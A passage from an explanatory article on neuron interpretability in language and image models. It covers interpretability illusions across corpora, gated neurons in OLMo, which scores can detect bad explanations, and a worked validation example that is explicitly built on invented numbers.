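A neuron's highest activations may account for only a small part of what it does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in the image model ResNet-50 to zero and measured how the model's predictions changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images with the highest activations accounted for 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

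Oikarinen and Weng write explanations as weighted sums of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, and fit the weights to the whole range of activations. This is essentially Nanda's picture of a neuron, with each concept's weight written into the explanation. The drawback is that a person or model has to judge how strongly every candidate concept is present in every input.

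Gated neurons have another complication. In OLMo and Llama, a neuron's value is

$$a=\text{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}})\cdot x_{\text{in}},\qquad \text{Swish}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Both inputs can be positive or negative, so there are four combinations, and two of them give a positive result. Gerstner and Schütze's tool, GLUScope, keeps separate top examples for each combination. They used it to study a neuron in OLMo's last layer whose output weights closely match the word "again":

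| $x_{\text{gate}}$ | $x_{\text{in}}$ | Neuron's value | Share of tokens | Pattern in the top examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Positive, up to 3.48 | 15%, with the row below | None obvious |
| − | + | Negative | 15%, with the row above | None obvious |
| + | − | Negative, down to −5.12 | 68% | Next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | − | Positive, up to 1.58 | 17% | "Again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

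The clearest pattern appears when both inputs are negative, but an ordinary list of top activations would miss it because the values are too small. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so when the gate is negative, the neuron's value is at most about 0.28 times the size of $x_{\text{in}}$. Even a value of 1.58 requires an $x_{\text{in}}$ of about −5.7 or lower.

Transluce's database partly addresses this by describing each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately. One neuron has high positive values on phrases such as "east coast" and strongly negative values on places in the Pacific Northwest. But for the OLMo neuron, both sets of examples would contain only cases with a positive gate and would still omit "again".

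### Describe what the neuron does to the output

Neo and colleagues argue that next-token neurons, such as the one that promotes "go", may not be subject to the interpretability illusion because their effect on the output should be the same in every corpus.

They also counted how many parts of the Pile supplied each set of top-activating prompts:

| Parts of the Pile in the set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
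|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sets | 4 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

None of the 50 sets came entirely from one part. Neo and colleagues caution that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values only in one kind of text, such as ordinary prose, and they did not study lower values. The count is also fairly weak evidence, because a set with 19 prompts from web pages and one from code would count as coming from two parts.

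Even if a neuron promotes the same word in every corpus, an explanation of when it is active may not hold across them. Neo and colleagues found a neuron that promotes "number". One attention head activates it in phrases such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases such as "passport number". An explanation based on sports reports would therefore differ from one based on application forms.

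The OLMo neuron shows that even a neuron's effect on the output can vary. Its output weights match "again", but its value is negative on more than two-thirds of tokens, where it makes "again" less likely. "Promotes 'again'" would therefore be the wrong description for most text. This problem is smaller for the neurons Neo and colleagues studied, because GPT-2 and Pythia don't use gated units and their neurons' values can only go slightly below zero.

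### Which scores can detect a bad explanation?

All these remedies need a score that falls when the explanation is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an invented neuron that responds to pets.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
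| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" has the same precision as the correct answer, and "animal" has the same recall. Intersection over union, the number of pictures that fit the explanation and activate the neuron divided by the number that do at least one of these, is lower for both than for the correct answer.

The team then ran 18 scores through the test described earlier, with labels made too broad or too narrow. A score passed if it fell for more than 90% of neurons. Five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. These are some of the scores that failed:

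| Problem | Scores |
|---|---|
| Misses explanations that are too broad | Recall, AUROC, correlation on top and random samples |
| Misses explanations that are too narrow | Precision, difference in average activation |
| Misses both | Accuracy, rank correlation |

Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. If a neuron is active on one input in a thousand, an explanation that covers two in a thousand still classifies about 99.9% of inputs correctly, so accuracy barely changes. For neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall detected explanations that were too broad.

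Transluce scored its descriptions on 20 top-activating excerpts and five random ones, a sample that favours broad descriptions. PRISM compares activations on generated text about a concept with those on control text, using a version of AUROC and the difference in average activation. Both measures favour narrow descriptions.

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared metrics on neurons whose correct explanations they already knew. Correlation was the best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on top-activating and random samples scored only 0.66. These results support choosing better metrics, but they don't justify testing on fewer corpora, because even the best metric can only detect errors that appear in the text it covers.

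### A worked example

The following test, which uses invented numbers, combines several of these remedies. Suppose a researcher has given the invented MLP unit from the newspaper the label "punishments" and wants to know whether the label holds in novels, code and food websites.

The researcher chooses an activation threshold using newspaper text and keeps it for all four corpora. From each corpus, the researcher takes two separate random draws, each containing:

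- **200 passages that fit the label**, chosen without looking at the unit's activation. The share that activate the unit is the precision.
- **200 passages that activate the unit**, chosen at random from everything above the threshold, not from the top. Someone who can't see the activations decides which ones fit the label, and the share that do is the recall.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a formula for choosing the sample size. With $m$ passages, 95% of estimates of such a share will be within $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2m)}$ of the true value, or within 0.10 for 200 passages. Errors are usually smaller. The formula applies when all the passages come from the same source, so each corpus needs its own sample.

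As a control, the researcher repeats the procedure for 20 directions, each a random mixture of units from the same layer, and writes their labels from the same newspaper. The researcher sets each direction's threshold so that the direction is active on as many newspaper passages as the unit.

| Corpus | Precision (two draws) | Recall (two draws) | Random directions (average precision, recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
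| Newspapers | 0.86, 0.83 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.41, 0.37 |
| Novels | 0.82, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.24, 0.21 |
| Code | 0.34, 0.31 | 0.72, 0.75 | 0.09, 0.12 |
| Food websites | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.16, 0.13 |

The label works about as well in novels as in newspapers. The averages differ by at most 0.03, which is no more than two samples from the same corpus differ. The unit also does far better than the random directions in both corpora, which is some reason to single it out.

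In code, only a third of the passages that fit the label activate the unit. The two draws gave similar results, so the low rate isn't noise. The researcher reads the failures and finds that most are comments that use "penalty" to mean a number subtracted from a score. The label is too broad, and "punishment of people or groups" would be better.

On food websites, the label is too narrow. Passages about punishment, such as a restaurant's fine for poor hygiene, still activate the unit, but about nine in ten of the passages that activate it have nothing to do with punishment. Most of those contain instructions to reduce something, so the unit needs a second label, "instructions to reduce an amount".

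The researcher wrote the new labels after seeing these passages, so the labels need to be tested on newly sampled ones. Suppose both labels then have a precision of at least 0.75 in all four corpora, and together they cover at least 75% of the activating passages in each. In that case, "punishments" fails as a general explanation, but the unit's meaning doesn't change between corpora. It responds to the same two things everywhere, and one of them is common only in food writing. The published explanation should give both labels, the threshold and the four corpora.

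If no label had worked on new samples from the food websites, the unit might have had no describable meaning there. If the random directions had scored as well as the unit, the labels could still have been accurate, but there would be no evidence that the unit was special.

The test can still miss rare patterns. Two draws together contain 400 activating passages per corpus. A pattern that accounts for 1% of the unit's activating passages has a 2% chance of being absent from both draws, but one that accounts for 0.1% has a 67% chance. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the unit.

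*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) sets out similar checks for sets of neurons that researchers have linked to a model's false statements. The checks include selecting the neurons again from at least five resampled datasets, comparing their effects with those of random neurons from the same layers, and repeating the selection on other datasets and models. In the resampling check, an average intersection over union below 0.7 between the selected sets is a concern. However, these checks concern which neurons to select, not what each one means.

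### Is a single neuron the right thing to explain?

Better tests won't help much if single neurons don't have describable meanings. Huang and colleagues question whether neurons are the best level of analysis, and their poor test results on GPT-2 give that doubt some support. Choi and colleagues, who favour neurons, report that some of their "bible" neurons are active on text unrelated to the Bible.

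Arora and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side, from their work on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sentences included ones such as "The athlete that the managers like". To test a set $C$ of MLP units, they let its units keep their real values and fixed all the others at their averages:

$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form, $M$ is the unaltered model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen units preserve the whole preference. They also checked that fixing only the chosen units at their averages removes the preference.

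About 100 units were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both measures. SAE features were needed in about the same numbers. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse, partly because they used MLP output coordinates instead of the units themselves and partly because they estimated each unit's importance less accurately.

Changing a single unit can also change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found a unit whose automatic description mentions state capitals. Scaling its value switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 examples.

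These results make neurons a reasonable choice for studying how a model performs a particular task. SAE features, by comparison, require training an autoencoder and reproduce the model's activations imperfectly. But a small set of units can be sufficient for a task even if each unit also does several unrelated things elsewhere. For example, a unit that helps the model choose between "is" and "are" in a template could respond to something quite different in Python code.

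Neither side has tested whether meanings are stable across domains. Huang and colleagues used English sentences, and Arora and colleagues used English templates and short questions, apart from the small multilingual test of opposites. The studies of Pythia and of Serbian text showed that the same question applies to SAE features.
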